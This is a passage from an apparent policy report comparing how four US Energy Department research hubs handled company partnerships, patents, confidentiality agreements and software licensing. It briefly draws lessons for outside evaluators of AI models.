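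Total sent scientists to work beside JBEI's researchers. The steering committee had two voting members from each side, all senior research managers, and met every three or four months to check progress. It decided whether to apply for patents and whether to start new projects. The partners moved to two new projects when their research on the industrial chemical hexene failed.

Total had half the votes only on the projects it had joined, so it could not block anyone else's work, whereas BP had half the votes on its institute's entire research programme. The case study's favourable account of the partnership comes from Total's own coordinator, Florence Mingardon, so Total's decision to keep paying for new projects is better evidence that the arrangement worked.

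An outside evaluator that expects to test several models from the same AI developer could also negotiate the general terms once. The first contract would probably be harder to agree on than the one between Total and JBEI, because the two sides would have to settle what the evaluator could publish about the developer's failures. Total and JBEI had no such problem, since both would benefit if the research succeeded.

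### Companies as founding partners

The Energy Department created the Critical Materials Institute (CMI) in response to a crisis in the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and efficient lamps. In 2010 China, which was producing 97 percent of the world's rare earths, announced limits on exports, and prices rose to about 25 times their earlier level. The institute, a hub at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, began work in 2013 with up to $120 million for five years. Its researchers looked for new sources of scarce materials, substitutes for them and better ways to recycle them.

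Unlike JBEI, CMI recruited companies while it was still writing its proposal. It wanted advice from every stage of the supply chain, and its early partners included the mining company Molycorp, the recycler Advanced Recovery and General Electric. It also chose companies that had no conflicts of interest. Existing partners had to agree unanimously before another could join, so any partner company could keep out a competitor.

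Each company partner did research under a subcontract, contributed money, or both. CMI received about $1 million a year in matching support, mostly from companies, on top of $25 million from the U.S. Department of Energy. The department's *Advance Class Waiver of Patent Rights for Technology Developed Under Subcontracts* let large companies keep title to the inventions they made at CMI. Its conditions, including a 20 percent cost share and manufacture in the United States, resembled those of the fossil-energy waiver.

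CMI's first director described the negotiations in an October 2014 interview, published as *Alex King and the Critical Materials Institute* (King, 2015). Every partner had to sign a master NDA and an IP management plan, and the lawyers for seven companies, seven universities and four national laboratories "took forever" to agree on them. When a lawyer changed jobs, the replacement would read the contract differently and the discussion more or less started again.

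King would "dearly love" to bring in one company, but its lawyers rejected a clause that all the other companies had accepted. King was unwilling to reopen the plan with everyone else and told the company to take it or leave it. The company could still talk to CMI, but without confidentiality protection. One lesson CMI reported to the U.S. Department of Energy was that many companies could not or would not accept certain IP clauses. Some signed anyway because they expected to gain enough from joining. CMI also thought that an informal connection with a company was better than none, even if it made inventions harder to control.

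King's interview is less reliable on who owned the results. King said that when CMI used federal money to pay General Electric for research, the results went into the public domain and anyone could license them. But an invention that requires a licence is not in the public domain, and the patent waiver let General Electric keep title. Thomas (2024), in *An Evaluation of the Patent Portfolio*, found General Electric listed as an owner of two groups of patents from CMI's research.

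### Secrets inside the group

King had little trouble persuading the partners to share information with each other, but it was harder to stop the information from spreading further. CMI had about 250 researchers in 2014, and most of them worked for other institutions and had other projects, sometimes with other companies. King had no direct authority over them. CMI needed a shared drive that only its researchers could open, but the partners' security systems were often incompatible.

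The NDA did not make companies fully open with one another either. CMI found that they talked more freely when competitors were not in the room, whether or not everyone had signed. An NDA may let a company sue a rival that misuses what it hears, but it can't stop the rival from learning it.

CMI's small project teams were a partial solution. CMI thought the best teams combined a few researchers with a company that could produce a new material and another that might buy it. These companies needed each other and had less reason to withhold information. A public body that works with several frontier AI developers will find it harder to form such pairs, because the developers compete directly. It would probably learn more by meeting them separately than by putting them all under one NDA.

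### First look, early look and a six-month option

CMI's partners got a "first look" at its inventions, while its affiliates got an "early look". Every company partner could also have a seat on CMI's Industry Council, and the affiliates elected two more members. Companies on the council could obtain a non-exclusive licence to use an invention in their own research, and the council had a six-month option to negotiate a commercial licence. The department's description leaves open how much earlier the first look came, when the six months began and whether the two elected affiliates shared in the option.

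Affiliates needed only the director's approval. Under the original plan, they would have paid an annual fee based on their size and type. According to the announcement *U.S. Department of Energy’s Critical Materials Institute offers membership program*, benefits increased with membership level and included licence options and early access to results.

In November 2015 CMI replaced this with a simpler and cheaper scheme. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and federally funded research centres paid $500 a year, most others paid $2,500, and federal agencies joined free. Ames Laboratory advertised newsletters, webinars, workshops and the chance to recruit students. Affiliates would also hear first about inventions available for licensing, as far as the fairness rules allowed, but licence options were no longer listed as a benefit. The lower price seems to have helped attract members. By April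 2016 CMI had gained ten new affiliates, bringing the total to 19, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Critical Materials Institute Gains Ten Industrial and Research Affiliates* (2016).

The fees cannot have mattered much to CMI's budget. Even if all 19 affiliates had paid the higher rate, they would have contributed $47,500 a year, or about 0.2 percent of the federal grant. CMI mainly wanted affiliates to tell it what industry needed. The department's battery hub used its affiliates in much the same way.

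### From invention reports to licences

CMI's researchers reported about 20 inventions in their first 15 months. King said all of them were responses to company requests. Each project also had a timetable showing when companies would choose materials for their next products, because a manufacturer that has just chosen a magnet has little use for a better one.

King acknowledged another reason for the high count. After three months, CMI told the department that it had three invention disclosures. The researchers heard that the department was pleased, and soon staff of the Senate committee that controls spending were calling to ask about the inventions. "You can produce endless numbers of invention disclosures if you want to," King said, but CMI tried not to report trivial ones. The same caution applies to JBEI's count of 192.

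By November 2015 CMI had 41 disclosures and 17 patent applications, but had licensed only one technology, a way of recovering rare earths with membranes. Two national laboratories had developed it, and U.S. Rare Earths had licensed it. An undated article from Ames Laboratory later put the total at ten licensed technologies. After ten years the U.S. Department of Energy counted 202 disclosures, 50 American patents and 50 licensed technologies. Licensing was slow to start, so anyone who judged CMI after its first two and a half years would have underestimated it.

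Thomas analysed the patents for the department and found that national laboratories dominated. Up to June 2023, CMI's research had led to 34 patent families, each a group of related patents on one invention. The contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory owned or co-owned 19 of them, and Iowa State University, which runs the Ames Laboratory, owned or co-owned 13. Eck Industries, a company that casts aluminium, had a share in six, more than any other company. Many of the families had several owners.

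CMI's patents were concentrated in metal recycling, lithium recovery and aluminium alloys. The largest companies in the field had done less work on lithium recovery and aluminium alloys, and Thomas suggested that CMI might be filling a gap. Another 68 patent families cited CMI's patents or cited patents that did. However, a citation does not show that anyone used the invention, and CMI's 34 families made up only 0.4 percent of patent families in the field.

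The latest totals come from April 2026, when CMI's current director testified before a House subcommittee (Lograsso, 2026, *Testimony of Thomas A. Lograsso*). Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, which misspells his name, lists more than 225 disclosures, 72 American patents, 45 licensed technologies and about $160 million in public and private investment. The department had earlier reported 50 licensed technologies. Some licences may have ended since then, or the two counts may have used different definitions.

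Alta Resources, a company, has recently licensed several technologies based on lanmodulin, a protein that can separate rare earths from other material, according to slides that the Critical Materials Innovation Hub (2026) presented in July. The older separation process uses strong acids and large amounts of solvent, and can take about 400 steps.

### Membership in 2026

CMI is now called the Critical Materials Innovation Hub. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) renewed it for a third term in August 2023, with up to $30 million a year for five years. It then had 36 industry members. The hub's slides from July 2026 list 20 industry partners, 17 universities and nine national laboratories. The earlier figure may have included affiliates, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that companies have left.

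The hub now offers three ways to take part, according to Ames National Laboratory's *CMI Membership* page. Partners, called team members, do research under a subcontract or share the cost, and sign an agreement that contains both the NDA and the IP management plan. Affiliates sign a separate agreement and pay a small fee. A company that wants only a particular piece of research can pay for it under a CRADA or a Strategic Partnership Project. JBEI moved to this last approach when it gave up its tiers, but CMI still offers cheap membership too.

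Affiliates pay the same fees as in 2015, according to Ames National Laboratory's *CMI Affiliates* page. The laboratory listed 12 affiliates in May 2024 and 38 two years later, including Ford, Lockheed Martin and many start-ups. Eleven of the 12 had stayed. Turnover has been much greater over a longer period, as only one of the 19 affiliates in the department's old case study, the metals company Phinix, was on either of the later lists.

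Affiliates still see less than partners do. At the Critical Materials Innovation Hub's annual meeting in September 2026, partners had their own meetings from 8 a.m., and affiliates joined them at 4 p.m. for a poster session. The invitation on the hub's *2026 CMI Annual Meeting* page encouraged affiliates to stay for the remaining days.

The hub has also started to advertise its inventions more actively. In September 2025 it held its first Industry Day, an online event where researchers presented seven technologies available for licensing in talks of five minutes each. Discussions with possible licensees began within days, according to Ames National Laboratory's *CMI technologies shared during inaugural Industry Day*.

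The Ames National Laboratory announced that Amazon and the hub's researchers are looking for ways to recover battery-grade graphite and other useful materials from waste. Amazon is contributing its AI tools and its experience of running a very large supply chain.

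## Shared software and confidential plant data at the reactor simulation hub, 2010 to 2020

The Energy Department's first hub, the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), charged companies no membership fee. It began work in 2010 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with about $25 million a year to build a "virtual reactor", software that predicts how the core of a nuclear power plant will behave. Its product, the Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications (VERA), combined programs from several institutions. CASL needed measurements from working power plants to check VERA's predictions, but companies often treat such data as proprietary.

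Ten institutions founded the hub. Four were national laboratories (Oak Ridge, Idaho, Los Alamos and Sandia) and three were universities (Michigan, North Carolina State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). The other three represented industry. They were Westinghouse, a commercial company that designs and sells reactors and fuel; the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that runs nuclear plants; and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for power companies. None of the three competed directly with the others, which must have made it easier to share code.

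### What the companies contributed

Companies contributed in kind by supplying experts at reduced rates, existing software, plant data or other services with a commercial value. In its 2015 case study of CASL, the U.S. Department of Energy gave the required share as "at least 50% of the cost of CASL operations".

That is hard to believe if it means half the cost of the whole hub. In its final report, CASL (2020) counted $231.6 million of spending over ten years, so companies would have had to contribute another $231.6 million in staff time, software and data to cover half of the total. The report's spending tables give no value for contributions in kind, but they show that $28.4 million, or 12 percent of the spending, went to industry for research and development.

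The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of U.S. and Foreign Patent Rights in Inventions* (2011) required much less. It let a large company keep title to its inventions if the company paid at least 20 percent of the cost of its own subcontract. If every industrial subcontractor had paid exactly 20 percent, the companies would have added about $7 million to the $28.4 million. If the case study meant half of each company's own subcontract, the companies would have contributed $28.4 million. In either case, public money covered about nine-tenths of the hub's cost or more.

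Money is probably a poor measure of what the companies contributed, because only a plant's operator has its operating records. Westinghouse, TVA and EPRI also supplied several of the "challenge problem integrators", who each planned the work on one practical problem and met the programmers at least monthly. One such problem was crud, a deposit that builds up on fuel rods and distorts the power across the core. In 2019, 57 percent of the 30 people on the team that applied VERA to real reactors came from industry, according to CASL's *Application and Validation* (2023).

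CASL gave the companies less formal power than BP had at Berkeley. The hub's director, at Oak Ridge, decided how to divide the budget after consulting the other senior managers, and the partners had no formal votes. Executives from the founding institutions sat on a board with up to four outsiders, but the board's role was to advise and oversee.

### The Industry Council

Companies that were not founders could join a separate Industry Council. By 2015 it represented 22 organisations, among them the three industrial founders. The others included Areva and Global Nuclear Fuel, which compete with Westinghouse, and firms that sell engineering software. Members normally covered their own time and travel, and most received no money from CASL. The council's job was to make sure the results were "used and useful", according to CASL's *Industry Council* page. An EPRI executive chaired it in the early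 years.

The council reviewed plans and products, and in 2018 its members told CASL which uses of VERA they valued most. They wanted help with crud, with radiation damage outside the core and with checking their existing software. Few were interested in simulating accidents involving a sudden surge in power or a loss of cooling water. Within two years that had changed, because power companies wanted to use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in the reactor longer, and they would need to show regulators that this was safe. CASL could help them because it had continued its accident work. A hub that based its research plan entirely on such a survey might have dropped that work.

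### An IP plan for software

CASL's *Archive* dates the members' IP management plan to 4 May 2011, a year after the department chose CASL. The plan had to deal with the possibility that a programmer might copy an old program into a new one and keep changing it until the two were hard to separate. The owner of the old program could then block the release of the new one. The inventors of a new electrolyte would rarely face this problem.

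CASL therefore asked every partner to declare its background IP before sharing it. The partner also had to state any restrictions. CASL surveyed the partners, put the resulting list in the plan and reviewed it periodically. Anyone outside the hub who wanted to use listed material needed a separate licence from its owner.

Each partner kept the foreground IP it created, as in most of the department's centres. Copyright mattered more than patents because the main product was software, and the department's waiver approved copyright in advance for every participant. The waiver also dropped the usual requirement to manufacture in the United States. The department reasoned that copying software would create few American jobs because the work needed only "one or two people" or a machine.

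A partner's rights to a derivative work, meaning a program built from an older one, depended on whether the older code was the hub's or someone's background IP. Commercial use, including running the program as a paid service for an outside customer, could require a separate licence. Restrictions on the older code, including open-source licence terms, could limit the release of anything built from it.

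The department also expected at least one industrial member to lend existing programs "for learning purposes", so that others could study them and write new code for VERA. Copyright doesn't normally protect the methods in a program, so writing new code could leave fewer owners with a claim on the finished product. However, a programmer who has just read the original may struggle to prove that the new version is independent.

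CASL planned four classes of licence for people who wanted to use the software:

- A government-use licence.
- A test and evaluation licence, for companies trying out unfinished versions.
- A non-commercial licence for research, teaching and other non-profit purposes.
- A commercial licence for businesses. The licensee could not pass the software to anyone else, and a company that wanted to redistribute it would need a separate product licence and the department's approval.

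Oak Ridge, Idaho, Los Alamos and the University of Michigan owned most of the software. They planned an inter-institutional agreement under which Oak Ridge would handle licensing for all four, much as Berkeley Lab did for the bioenergy institute. Oak Ridge still had to respect conditions set by the individual owners. The licences would be non-exclusive, so Westinghouse's competitors could use software that Westinghouse had helped to develop.

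### From COBRA-TF to CTF

One of VERA's components began as COBRA-TF, a program that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed in the early 1980s to calculate how water flows and boils in the narrow channels between fuel rods. The laboratory later became a contributing partner of CASL.

CASL's archive lists a report from December 2012 on making COBRA-TF run faster by dividing its work among many processors. By April 2014 researchers had connected it to another program, MPACT, and used the two to simulate a full reactor core. MPACT calculates how neutrons behave and how much power each rod produces, and COBRA-TF calculates the temperature and density of the water around the rods. The density affects how well the water slows neutrons, which changes the power, so the two calculations have to agree. In June 2014 CASL issued a user manual for the modernised program, now called CTF. A report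 comparing its results with experiments followed in August.

An individual user can now request CTF as part of VERA. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *VERA License* page directs users to the Radiation Safety Information Computing Center, which distributes nuclear software. The user signs a licence and an export control agreement, and CASL reserves the right to refuse. The published terms don't require the user to approach Pacific Northwest, which was not one of the four main owners. If that laboratory had declared rights in COBRA-TF as background IP, an outside user might have needed a second licence from it. By listing such claims at the start, CASL could learn about them before spending years building on the code.

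### Plant data and confidentiality

TVA gave CASL detailed historical records and measurements from its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CASL milestone validates reactor model using TVA data*. The researchers simulated the tests that operators carry out when they start a reactor, then compared the results with TVA's measurements. CASL made one manager responsible for finding and archiving suitable plant data. The industry staff who led work on particular problems also asked their employers what data the companies could release. This was easier for them than for an Oak Ridge scientist because they knew what data existed and whom to ask.

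Unlike the bioenergy institute's advisers, everyone on the Industry Council had to sign a master NDA, which covered the hub's research plans and any partner's proprietary information. A company had to identify confidential information when disclosing it, and confirm in writing anything it had only said or shown. CASL still published the council's agendas, minutes and supporting material on its public website, after making sure that they contained only open information. Despite the NDA, 22 organisations joined the council, perhaps because many hoped to use the software.

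A separate Technology Control Plan set out how staff should store, process and send sensitive data. It covered companies' proprietary information and material subject to export controls, which limit what Americans may share with foreigners. Export controls were a practical concern because CASL's members included Imperial College London and its council included the French companies EDF and Areva. All staff had to take training on the rules. CASL also labelled its reports to show which pages were open, proprietary or export-controlled, so that the rest of a report could be shared even if some pages were sensitive.

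The first four AP1000 reactors, a new Westinghouse design, started up in China in 2018 and 2019. A table in CASL's final report calls them plants A to D and gives only the differences between VERA's predictions and the measurements. Operators dissolve boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the cooling water to keep the chain reaction steady at start-up, and VERA's predictions of the amount needed were off by 6 to 14 parts per million. CASL made these predictions before the reactors started, so it could not have adjusted the software to fit the results. The table is a useful example of what a hub can publish, because it shows how accurate VERA was without revealing much about any one plant. Readers do, however, have to trust the hub's measurements.

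Some data never had to leave the company that owned it. Westinghouse itself compared VERA's results with measurements from 11 plants over 27 fuel cycles, the periods between refuellings, and found that the agreement was generally very good. The department had intended companies to use the finished software in a similar way, by licensing VERA, entering their own confidential data and using the results in applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator.

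### Test stands

CASL began giving VERA to companies before the software was finished. In a "test stand", a company or other host received part of the software and ran it on a problem of its own choosing, with limited help. It then wrote a report on its results and any faults or limitations it found. The founding industrial partners hosted the first three test stands. Westinghouse simulated the start-up of its AP1000 reactor, EPRI compared CASL's fuel model with its own standard program, and TVA studied an irregularity in the water flow at the bottom of a reactor vessel.

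Westinghouse hosted the first test stand, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CASL, Westinghouse simulate neutron behavior in AP1000 reactor core* describes as a way to try CASL's tools in industry. CASL had been developing VERA on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, but its chief computational scientist, John Turner, wanted a product that could run on the smaller machines companies use. When VERA reproduced measurements from past reactor start-ups, Westinghouse's engineers were "impressed by its accuracy", according to R&D World's article of the same title. This gave them more confidence in VERA's predictions for the AP1000, which had not yet started up anywhere. Westinghouse was a partner in CASL and would benefit if VERA succeeded, so its praise is weaker evidence than the measurements from China four years later.

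The department's account of the first three test stands gives few details of what went wrong. It does report that the hosts taught CASL how to make the software easier to use, how to fit it into companies' existing work and what support they would need. CASL recommended that other hubs also release early versions so that users can influence a product during development.

In a later test stand, in 2018, CASL and NuScale used VERA to study crud in NuScale's planned small reactor, where water circulates without pumps. They found that the coolant would flow more slowly than in large reactors, and that the material forming the crud would contain more iron and less nickel. VERA's calculations of the core's nuclear behaviour agreed with those of a more exact method. However, the team could not check the crud predictions against measurements because no NuScale reactor was operating, so it varied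 its assumptions to see which ones affected the results most.

A test-stand host could report faults frankly because the software was somebody else's and CASL wanted to know about them. An AI developer may not welcome an outside evaluator's findings in the same way. Test stands are a better precedent for letting developers try a public body's evaluation software on their own models and report where the software fails.

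### Licences and users

The four main owners had an inter-institutional agreement by March 2015, when R&D World's *Boosting light-water reactor research* (2015) reported that CASL's technology would go to industry and academia under it. In the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos Boosts Light-Water Reactor Research*, Kathleen McDonald of Los Alamos said the agreement "streamlines access" to the software. The department's case study from the same year still describes the agreement as under development, perhaps because the text was out of date or the owners had some terms left to settle.

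The first commercial licence took about five more years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *VERA nuclear reactor simulation software licensed commercially for first time* (2020) announced in March 2020 that EPRI had received it, although CASL's final report dates the licence to 2019. The licence covered all of VERA and let EPRI use the software to provide services to its member power companies. EPRI had been a CASL partner since the centre was founded a decade earlier, so this first sale was little evidence of demand from outside the partnership.

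Licensing terms were probably not the main cause of the delay. Nuclear companies also needed evidence that Oak Ridge controlled changes to the software and tracked its errors, and CASL did not bring VERA up to the industry's quality standard until 2019. Westinghouse carried out the audit at Oak Ridge that August. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *VERA Release* page calls the audit independent, which is somewhat overstated because Westinghouse had helped to found the hub. However, Westinghouse expected to rely on the software, so it had a good reason to look for problems.

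By September 2020 CASL had issued six commercial licences and had 11 more pending, which the final report's table of achievements counts together as 17. The hub had also issued 397 licences to individuals for research and development.

In 2019 the department provided $3 million to start a VERA Users Group, which offers training, technical support and access to large computers. The money was meant to last until the group could support itself from annual fees and move from Oak Ridge to a private organisation. By September 2020 it had 68 members from 23 organisations. Only members have access to the quality programme, including its reports of software errors. This gives companies a reason to join, but it is an awkward way to fund safety software, because a licence holder who hasn't joined could miss a warning about a fault.

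The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a member. In 2018 Congress directed CASL to spend some of its money on working with the regulator. The commission's staff learned to use the software and ran their own analyses, which should help them question a company's calculations.

Access to VERA is still restricted. According to Oak Ridge's licensing page, individuals can get it only if they are American citizens or permanent residents living in the United States. A foreign student at an American university would usually not qualify. Individuals can license VERA for government use or for test and evaluation, but the separate non-commercial licence that CASL planned does not appear on the page. A company can buy a licence for its whole organisation and use computers at Idaho National Laboratory. Simulating a quarter of a commercial reactor's core at CASL's usual level of detail takes at least 500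 processor cores, so a licence may be little use without a large computer.

The Department of Energy (2024) stated in a December letter that its nuclear energy office, which funded CASL, prefers that the technology it pays for be either dedicated to the public or licensed non-exclusively. VERA's commercial licences already fit the second option. Dedicating VERA to the public would be much harder because of the export controls and any restrictions that came with the older code.

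VERA is still in use. The American Nuclear Society advertised a 2025 workshop where staff from Oak Ridge and the company VeraCity Nuclear would teach it, including new features for boiling-water reactors, which CASL had only begun to model. The research in *VERA-Enabled High-Fidelity Excore Transport Applications with Shift* (2025) used models and computing time from the Users Group and money from a federal small-business grant. Oak Ridge is also using VERA to help existing plants increase their output, according to a July 2026 post on a nuclear workers' forum summarizing a laboratory article (Marlin, *ORNL’s modeling and simulation capabilities are accelerating nuclear deployment*).

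## The battery hub's patent pool and affiliates, 2012 to 2026

Anyone outside the reactor hub who wanted to use a partner's older code needed a separate licence from its owner. The Energy Department's battery hub, the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR), tried to spare companies the need for separate licences. Its members pooled the inventions they made there with some they already owned, and Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, handled licensing for the whole pool.

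Argonne led JCESR from 2012 to 2023. In its first five years, JCESR aimed to develop a battery that stored five times as much energy as existing ones of the same size or weight, at one-fifth of the cost. It left lithium-ion batteries to others and studied less developed chemistries, such as lithium-sulfur and magnesium.

The fullest account of JCESR's agreements is the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Industrial Consortia Initiative Case Study* (2015), which JCESR wrote. *Written Statement of George Crabtree* (Crabtree, 2015), which JCESR's first director gave to Congress that June, adds more detail. JCESR was then halfway through its first term and might want a second, so its managers had good reason to present the arrangements favourably. Outside accounts contain little about the contracts. AIP's *House Hearing Finds Support for DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2015) described the session where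 Crabtree testified as low-key and reported considerable support for the hubs from both parties.

### Partners

JCESR started with 14 partners: five national laboratories, five universities, three companies and Clean Energy Trust, a non-profit that kept the hub in touch with entrepreneurs and investors. The case study counts the trust as a fourth "industrial partner". Of the companies, Dow worked on battery materials, Applied Materials on manufacturing equipment and Johnson Controls on prototypes.

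The heads of the partner institutions sat on a Governance Committee, which Argonne's director chaired. They could commit their own organisations and advise on strategy, but JCESR's director and deputies made the management decisions. The three companies together had far less power than BP had at Berkeley.

The U.S. Department of Energy's call for proposals, *Energy Innovation Hub* (2012), required each company to pay at least the usual 20 percent of the cost of its own work. If a company didn't pay, the lead institution was responsible for the shortfall.

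In return, a partner could steer the research towards a product it might make. Johnson Controls, the largest manufacturer of lead-acid batteries, met JCESR's researchers to agree on what a prototype would have to achieve before the company would consider manufacturing it. They set targets for its energy, power, charging rate and working life, and planned to model its cost together. Johnson Controls seems to have promised only to consider manufacturing a prototype that met the targets.

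JCESR also paid for research at six institutions that were not partners, including MIT, Harvard and the research arm of United Technologies. A company could therefore receive JCESR's money without a seat on the committee.

When JCESR announced its first research teams and budgets, its researchers had many questions, but its original structure included no managers at the partner institutions to handle them. JCESR then set up a panel with one manager from each partner, who talked with its leaders every two weeks.

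### Affiliates

Affiliates had no role in running JCESR and took part in research only "as appropriate". It had 45 of them when the programme began in January 2013 and more than 80 two years later. Its affiliates page later listed about 110, although the text on the page gave the total as both "more than 100" and "nearly one-hundred". The list includes General Motors, Bosch and LG Chem, along with start-ups, universities, electricity companies and the Town of Normal, Illinois.

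Organisations joined by sending an email explaining how they were contributing to energy storage. The page lists no fee, so membership was probably free, unlike at the critical-materials hub.

JCESR invited its affiliates to an annual meeting, where they could hear about the research and talk to the researchers. About 75 people attended in May 2015, and JCESR used two sessions to ask them about technical and commercial opportunities. Two regional events in late 2014, in Illinois and in Buffalo, New York, drew about 120 people each. The published benefits for affiliates did not include an option on a licence or an early look at inventions. In practice, affiliates gave JCESR advice and received information and contacts.

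Some affiliates had more influence than their formal status suggests. General Electric, General Atomics and Case Western Reserve University also had people on JCESR's advisory committee. In October 2014 the committee urged JCESR to be clear about whether each prototype was meant to test a material, an engineering design or a product.

Entry was easy, so direct competitors could belong, and Duracell, Energizer and Rayovac were all affiliates. Competitors can attend the same conference with little risk if nobody there presents anything secret. JCESR's confidentiality agreement covered discussions among its members, so affiliates presumably saw only what JCESR was ready to make public.

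The Responsible Battery Coalition became an affiliate in October 2018. The Auto Channel's *Responsible Battery Coalition Accepted by Argonne National Laboratory as Affiliate* (2018) quotes the coalition's director on being "very fortunate to be able to deepen our collaboration with the national energy labs". For an organisation like this, the connection to the labs may have been worth more than access to any particular invention.

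### Signing before applying

The department published its call on 1 February 2012 and closed it on 31 May. Each application had to include a proposed IP management plan, with a simple way to license inventions and a way to share the royalties. The department could consider the plan when choosing a winner. JCESR's members signed theirs before they applied.

The reactor hub had settled its plan only after the department selected it. A partner that dislikes one clause can hold up everyone else once a centre has its grant, but before the application goes in, the others can apply without that partner. JCESR also had fewer companies to satisfy than the critical-materials hub, where negotiations dragged on.

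JCESR kept this advantage by requiring everyone it funded to accept the plan and a shared NDA, including researchers who joined later and had no part in drafting either. A public funder of AI safety research could impose the same condition on universities, but it would have less leverage over a frontier AI developer, which doesn't need the grant.

The shared NDA covered all JCESR-related discussions among the members. It also authorised Argonne to sign NDAs for the whole partnership, without the exception for Sandia that the bioenergy institute had.

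### What went into the pool

The plan set out who would own inventions before they were made. The usual federal rules on title applied, including a waiver the department expected to issue for large companies. Pooling seems to have changed only who negotiated the licences, not who owned the inventions.

JCESR pooled new inventions that its researchers made with federal money, as well as those from research funded by outside sponsors if they were available for broad licensing. Members could also contribute background IP, which the case study calls a "novel feature".

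Pooling could solve the problem of the old additive patent that blocks the use of a new electrolyte, but only if the patent's owner put it into the pool. A battery maker could then license both inventions from Argonne in one negotiation. Otherwise it would still need a second licence.

It is hard to tell how much background IP the members contributed. The case study gives no numbers. Crabtree described only pooling inventions that JCESR had funded, and JCESR's licensing page advertises only inventions from its own research. Pooling older patents was the most original part of the plan, but there is little evidence that it made much difference.

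JCESR's plan promised the industrial partners no exclusive rights in advance, whereas BP had obtained much stronger rights at Berkeley. Under the general policy on Argonne National Laboratory's website in early 2013, a licence could still be exclusive, depending on the invention and the licensee's line of business. Dow could ask for an exclusive licence, but so could its competitors.

JCESR published its basic findings in journals and open databases for the whole industry to use, rather than putting them in the pool. By 2015 one database listed 15,000 organic molecules that might be useful in electrolytes. Participants could still withhold commercially sensitive data for up to five years, as under a CRADA.

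### The IP council

Every member sent a lawyer or technology-transfer officer to an Intellectual Property Management Council, which JCESR's IP manager led. The council dealt with disagreements that might hinder joint research and helped decide how to bring inventions to market. The IP staff also compared JCESR's research areas with its members' skills, likely demand from companies and other possible sources of funding. JCESR's leaders used the results to decide which areas to examine further.

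From July 2014 the council also discussed possible licence negotiations. Because the companies had representatives on the council, Dow's lawyer could apparently have learned during the negotiations that a rival chemical company wanted a particular electrolyte. The NDA would have barred Dow from misusing this information, but Dow would still have known it. The obvious safeguard is to have any company with an interest in the outcome leave the discussion. Neither JCESR's case study nor Crabtree's testimony mentions such a rule.

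A second group, the Venture Advisory Council, brought in venture capital firms twice a year. The firms assessed which inventions might support a new company, told JCESR about competing firms and suggested commercial partners. They regularly saw JCESR's technology, which is more than affiliates were formally offered.

In its call, the department asked applicants to explain how members would divide royalties and shares in new companies. JCESR's published accounts contain no formula for this, so other centres cannot copy this part of the plan or compare it with the bioenergy institute's.

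### How a company would get a licence

A partner such as Dow would probably hear about a new electrolyte early, from its own researchers or its representative on the council. Under the shared NDA, the partner could discuss unpublished details straight away.

A company outside the partnership, such as Duracell, might first learn of the electrolyte from a patent, JCESR's list of available technologies, or an affiliates' meeting. To see unpublished data, it would first have to sign an NDA, but only with Argonne, so it would not need to approach each university and laboratory that had worked on the electrolyte.

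After that, Argonne's general licensing procedure would be much the same for both:

1. The company submits a commercialisation plan. Argonne National Laboratory looks for licensees that can manage the money, further research, manufacturing and marketing that a product needs.
2. The two sides choose the type of agreement. The company might take a full commercial licence or begin with an option.
3. They negotiate the terms individually, because Argonne has no standard licence.
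4. Argonne's legal department drafts the contract.

If the electrolyte needed more work first, either company could pay for research at Argonne under a CRADA or a Strategic Partnership Project. The company could license background IP as part of the deal, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

The plan gave Dow no stronger claim to the licence than Duracell had, so Dow's advantage would be earlier information and closer contact with the inventors. That may be enough if the electrolyte is one of several a company could use, but a company planning to spend heavily on a factory might want more certainty.

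### Patents, licences and start-ups

By June 2015 JCESR's researchers had reported 26 inventions, and JCESR had pursued two licences. It expected to complete one soon with an affiliate, so affiliates could reach serious negotiations even though they had no vote and apparently paid no fee. JCESR broke off the other after a year because it was unsure whether the rights might eventually pass to a foreign owner. Foreign companies such as Bosch and LG Chem could be affiliates, but they might have found it harder to get a licence.

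JCESR made 66 inventions in total, 41 in its first term and 25 in its second, according to July 2023 slides by Vetrano and Srinivasan in *DOE’s Fundamental Science Underpinning Energy Storage*. The largest group, with 22 inventions, involved molecules that store charge in the liquid of a flow battery, which pumps its liquids from tanks. At the end of the first term, the trade publication Daily Energy Insider had reported more than 100 inventions in *Argonne’s Joint Center for Energy Storage Research renewed under 5-year, $120 mln*, perhaps because it used a looser definition.

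JCESR's licensing page reports more than 30 patents but names no licensees. The 2023 slides and Argonne National Laboratory's *Joint Center for Energy Storage Research*, a summary from after the hub closed, don't give a number of licences either, or state whether the affiliate signed the licence that was nearly complete in 2015. The pool's main purpose was licensing, but JCESR published almost nothing that would let an outsider judge whether it succeeded.

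The three start-ups are better documented. JCESR researchers co-founded all three. Nitash Balsara's works on solid electrolytes, Brett Helms's on membranes, and Yet-Ming Chiang's on batteries that can discharge over many days. The slides also name six former JCESR researchers who worked at the companies, one of them as a co-founder and chief executive. Much of what JCESR passed on to industry may have been people with the right training. The slides describe the companies only as "inspired" by JCESR, which does not show that any of them licensed a patent from the pool.

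Argonne's summary and the slides both credit JCESR with more than $900 million in later funding. The slides attribute just over $55 million of this, about 6 percent, to industry and the department's applied research offices, but don't break down the rest. Investors in the three start-ups may have provided much of it, in which case the total mostly reflects confidence in a few companies.

The bioenergy and critical-materials centres received about as much federal funding as JCESR, but each reported about three times as many inventions, and both published their licensing totals. JCESR did more basic science than either and produced over 1,000 publications, so its lower invention count does not prove that the pool failed. But nothing in the record suggests that pooling led to more licences than the other centres' simpler arrangements.

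### The second term

In 2017, before JCESR's first term ended, House appropriators proposed eliminating the hubs, AIP reported. The chair of the House science committee did not mention the cuts at a hearing the following week, but praised federal support for "early-stage research discoveries" that industry could build on.

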